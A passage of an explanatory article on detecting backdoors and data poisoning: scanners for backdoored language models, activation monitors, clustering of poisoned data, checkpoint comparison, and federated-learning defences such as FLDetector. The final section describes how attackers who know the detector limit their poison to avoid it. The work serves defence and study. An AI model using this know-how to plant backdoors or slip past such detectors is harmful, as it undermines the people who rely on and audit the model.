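Microsoft warns that its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that when the trigger instead caused models to write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoors, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and cannot scan a model available only through queries.

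A trigger can also be defined by meaning rather than exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether Microsoft's approach would work on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The backdoored model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only whether the model would leak relevant text, not the complete scanner, but the scanner can rank only phrases from the text that the model generates.

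In a study posted on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the defender an easier task. The defender already knows the harmful action and has to find what triggers it, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. The researchers searched inside the model for a change that produces the action, then tried to interpret that change. These methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

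A defender who can monitor a model's internal activity during use may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier trained on a backdoored model's internal values detected when the model was about to misbehave. The classifier scored misbehaving cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. The experiments used purpose-built models, and this kind of monitor warns only after someone uses the trigger.

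### Attacks without a trigger

Some poisoning attacks leave no trigger for a scanner to find. In Geiping and colleagues' example, the attacker wants a security system to let one particular bag through. The model is wrong about that bag and perhaps some very similar pictures, but it has no trigger that works on luggage in general. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that detectors based on reconstructing a trigger fail against such attacks, and propose a separate method for them. A defender could test a picture of the bag, but has no obvious way to learn from the model which picture to test.

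An attack on general accuracy causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which a defender can count, and hides nothing in the model. With 10,000 labelled test pictures, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 80% by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a drop from 85% to 80% is easy to measure. But as Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out, the defender has to know that the model should have reached 85%. The defender can find out by training a comparison model on trusted data, or by looking for a sudden fall in accuracy across earlier checkpoints.

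Neural Cleanse counts a false association as a backdoor only if a trigger activates it. A model that passes the scan may therefore still misidentify a particular person or perform badly overall because of poisoned data.

### Looking for poison in the data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One common method compares the trained network's internal representations of the examples. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a version in which the defender uses a clustering algorithm to separate clean inputs from those with the trigger, then removes or relabels the suspicious ones and retrains the model.

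Hong and colleagues' backdoor, in which a white square makes the network label any item of clothing a "coat", shows why this can work. Suppose the original training set has 60,000 pictures in ten equal classes, and the attacker adds 600 pictures marked with the square and labelled "coat". The coat class then contains 6,000 real coats and 600 marked pictures, mostly of other clothes. The network learns to label both groups "coat", but it recognises the real coats by their shape and the others by the square.

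In a simplified example, the network's last internal layer has two values, one that responds to the shape of a coat and one that responds to the square. Real coats might have values near (6, 1), and marked shoes might have values near (1, 7). The clustering algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats. It ends with one group of about 6,000 pictures and another of about 600. The defender looks at a few pictures from the smaller group and finds shoes with white squares.

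A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the model's internal values for a class vary most, then removes the examples farthest from the average along that direction. In the coat class, the direction runs roughly from the real coats to the marked pictures, and the marked pictures are farther from the average because there are fewer of them.

Both methods need the poisoned data, a model trained on it, and enough poison to form a recognisable group. The poison must also look different from the rest of its class inside the network. Subtly altered pictures with correct labels may not look different, since a picture of a coat with slightly changed pixels still resembles a coat. The filter in Liu and Ditzler's tests missed most examples of this kind. A class may also split into groups without any poisoning, as coats might split into raincoats and fur coats.

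It is unclear how to apply this to pretraining language models, because web text does not come in labelled classes and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. A defender who knew the trigger could search the text for it, so a scanner that recovers triggers from the final model is useful even when the data are available.

### Comparing checkpoints

A defender who has kept an older copy of the model may be able to detect an attacker who adapts its poison to the current one. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, designed a detector for Pang and colleagues' attack, in which a quiet phase prepares the model for a sudden collapse. The attacker makes very small changes to each picture, chosen to affect the model's current parameters, and these changes affect the parameters of an earlier checkpoint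 differently.

The detector gives each incoming picture x the score

D( f(x; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x; θₜ) )

where f(x; θₜ) is the set of probabilities that the current model assigns to the classes, f(x; θₜ₋ₖ) is the set assigned by a checkpoint from k training passes earlier, and D measures the difference between them. For example, suppose there are two classes and the old checkpoint gives them 60% and 40%. If the current model gives 70% and 30%, the score is about 0.02. If it gives 90% and 10%, the score is about 0.31.

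Clean pictures also get higher scores as the checkpoints move further apart, because the model keeps learning. The table shows average scores for clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with three networks.

| Network | 4 passes back (clean / poisoned) | 20 passes back | 28 passes back | 36 passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 1.58 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.46 / 4.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 1.98 / 3.65 | 5.70 / 14.54 |
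| Small convolutional network | 0.43 / 1.04 | 0.46 / 1.91 | 1.05 / 3.74 | 1.89 / 5.80 |

With VGG-11, the poisoned pictures had lower average scores than the clean ones at most of the shorter intervals. A defender who kept only recent checkpoints of that network would have missed the attack or suspected the wrong pictures. Because the scores are averages, they do not show how many individual pictures a given threshold would catch.

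Zhu, Guo and colleagues adjust the pixels of suspicious pictures to lower the model's loss, instead of discarding the pictures, and stop once the score falls below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut a model's accuracy from 86.3% to 50.4% without a defence and to 77.3% with this one. Clipping the gradients, which doesn't require old checkpoints, kept accuracy at 75.1%. Without an attack, accuracy was slightly higher with clipping (86.2%) than with pixel adjustment (84.7%). The training history contains evidence of the attack, but using it in this test kept accuracy only 2.2 percentage points higher than clipping did.

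### Checking a client's updates over time

A federated server cannot inspect the clients' data, but it may be able to follow what each client sends from round to round. *FLDetector* (2022) uses this history to look for malicious clients. It predicts each client's next update from the previous one and from how the global model has changed since:

predicted update = previous update + H · (current model − previous model)

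Here H is the server's estimate, from earlier rounds, of how quickly gradients change as the parameters move. Suppose the updates are gradients and a client last sent 0.10 for a single parameter. If H is 2 and the global parameter has since moved by −0.02, the server predicts 0.10 + 2 · (−0.02) = 0.06. An honest client might send 0.07, while a malicious one might send −0.30. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into two distinct groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors.

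This works only if honest clients are predictable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often could not accurately identify malicious clients when clients had different kinds of data. The server also needs several updates from the same client, so it cannot use this method to check phones that take part only once.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* instead proposes investigating after the attack. Its method, FLForensics, starts with an input that the poisoned model misclassifies and uses stored training information to find the clients responsible. It identified malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all the experiments. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients, whereas a simpler version that relied only on the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them. FLForensics improves on FLDetector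 partly because the investigator knows what the attack did, but the investigation cannot begin until someone notices a wrong answer.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation removes the evidence that both of these methods use. The clients agree on random numbers that cancel when the server adds their updates. For instance, one hospital adds 7.31 to its update and another subtracts 7.31 from its own. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the total is correct.

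In the earlier example, nine hospitals proposed a change of +0.1 to a parameter and a malicious one proposed −5. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −4.1. It would receive the same total if all ten hospitals had honestly proposed −0.41. Without individual clients' updates, the server can't run FLDetector, use FLForensics to trace an attack to a client afterwards, or apply robust rules such as Krum or the median.

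The server still has the sequence of global models. It can test each one on whatever labelled data it has and find the round in which accuracy fell, but it cannot tell which hospital caused it. If it aggregates the hospitals in two groups of five, it receives totals of 0.5 and −4.6, which narrows the search to one group. But totals from smaller groups reveal more about each hospital's data, which secure aggregation was supposed to protect.

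Clients could also attach cryptographic proofs that their updates are within a length limit. The proofs would rule out the −5 without revealing the others' values, but they, like norm bounding, would not restrict an update's direction.

### Training records as evidence

When one company trains a model for another, the trainer can keep records that let an outsider check the work. These would include the data, the order in which the program used them, the settings, the random numbers and regular checkpoints. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the resulting parameters match the saved ones. Unlike the cryptographic proofs in the last section, this needs no special mathematics, but the auditor has to redo part of the training.

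An audit of this kind could expose someone who edited the weights between two checkpoints or used data missing from the record. But auditors usually have the resources to repeat only a sample of the training. If the record has 1,000 stretches of training, the trainer tampered with one, and the auditor repeats 50 at random, the chance of repeating the altered stretch is 5%. The auditor also has to allow for small differences, because computers may round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation. A trainer could try to hide a small change within that allowance.

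A perfect match, like the cryptographic proofs, does not rule out poisoned data. The records also take up a lot of space. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints need about 26 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's values.

Records are more useful once somebody has found a trigger, because they can then provide evidence that the finished model alone could not. If the backdoor persisted after the model learned it, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough to locate the change among about 1,000 checkpoints. The investigator can then search for the trigger in the data used between the last checkpoint without the backdoor and the first one with it.

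### How the attacker's view affects detection

The experiments described here mostly compare detectors or kinds of attack, rather than varying what attackers can see of the training and measuring how easy their backdoors are to find in the finished model. Readers therefore have to infer the effect of visibility from separate results.

Visibility into training can affect detection only by changing what the attacker does, because a finished model contains no record of what the attacker saw. If an attacker who saw none of the training state and one who read every checkpoint produced exactly the same parameters, a scanner that examines only the final model could not tell the two attacks apart.

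Microsoft's scanner tries to get the model to repeat text like the documents a blind attacker plants on the web, which contain both the trigger and the unwanted response. An attacker who can test the model during training could stop poisoning the data as soon as the backdoor works, which might leave less poison for the model to memorise. Someone who edits the weights directly needs no poisoned text, so the scanner may have nothing to extract.

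An attack that reacts to the training can also leave evidence. Fang and colleagues' attack kept reversing direction in response to the genuine updates, the sort of inconsistency FLDetector is designed to detect. Zhu, Guo and colleagues' detector works because the attacker fits each picture to the current parameters. In both cases, the defender needs a history of the training to use the evidence.

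Attackers gain a clearer advantage from knowing how the detector works, but they may have to do less damage to avoid detection. Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that the defender compared checkpoints. The attacker therefore limited how much its pictures would stand out. This attacker needs an older copy of the model, which a federated client could have saved from an earlier round. Against a model with no defence, the final batch reduced accuracy by 30.0 percentage points when the attacker ignored the detector and by 5.4 points under the strictest limit tested.
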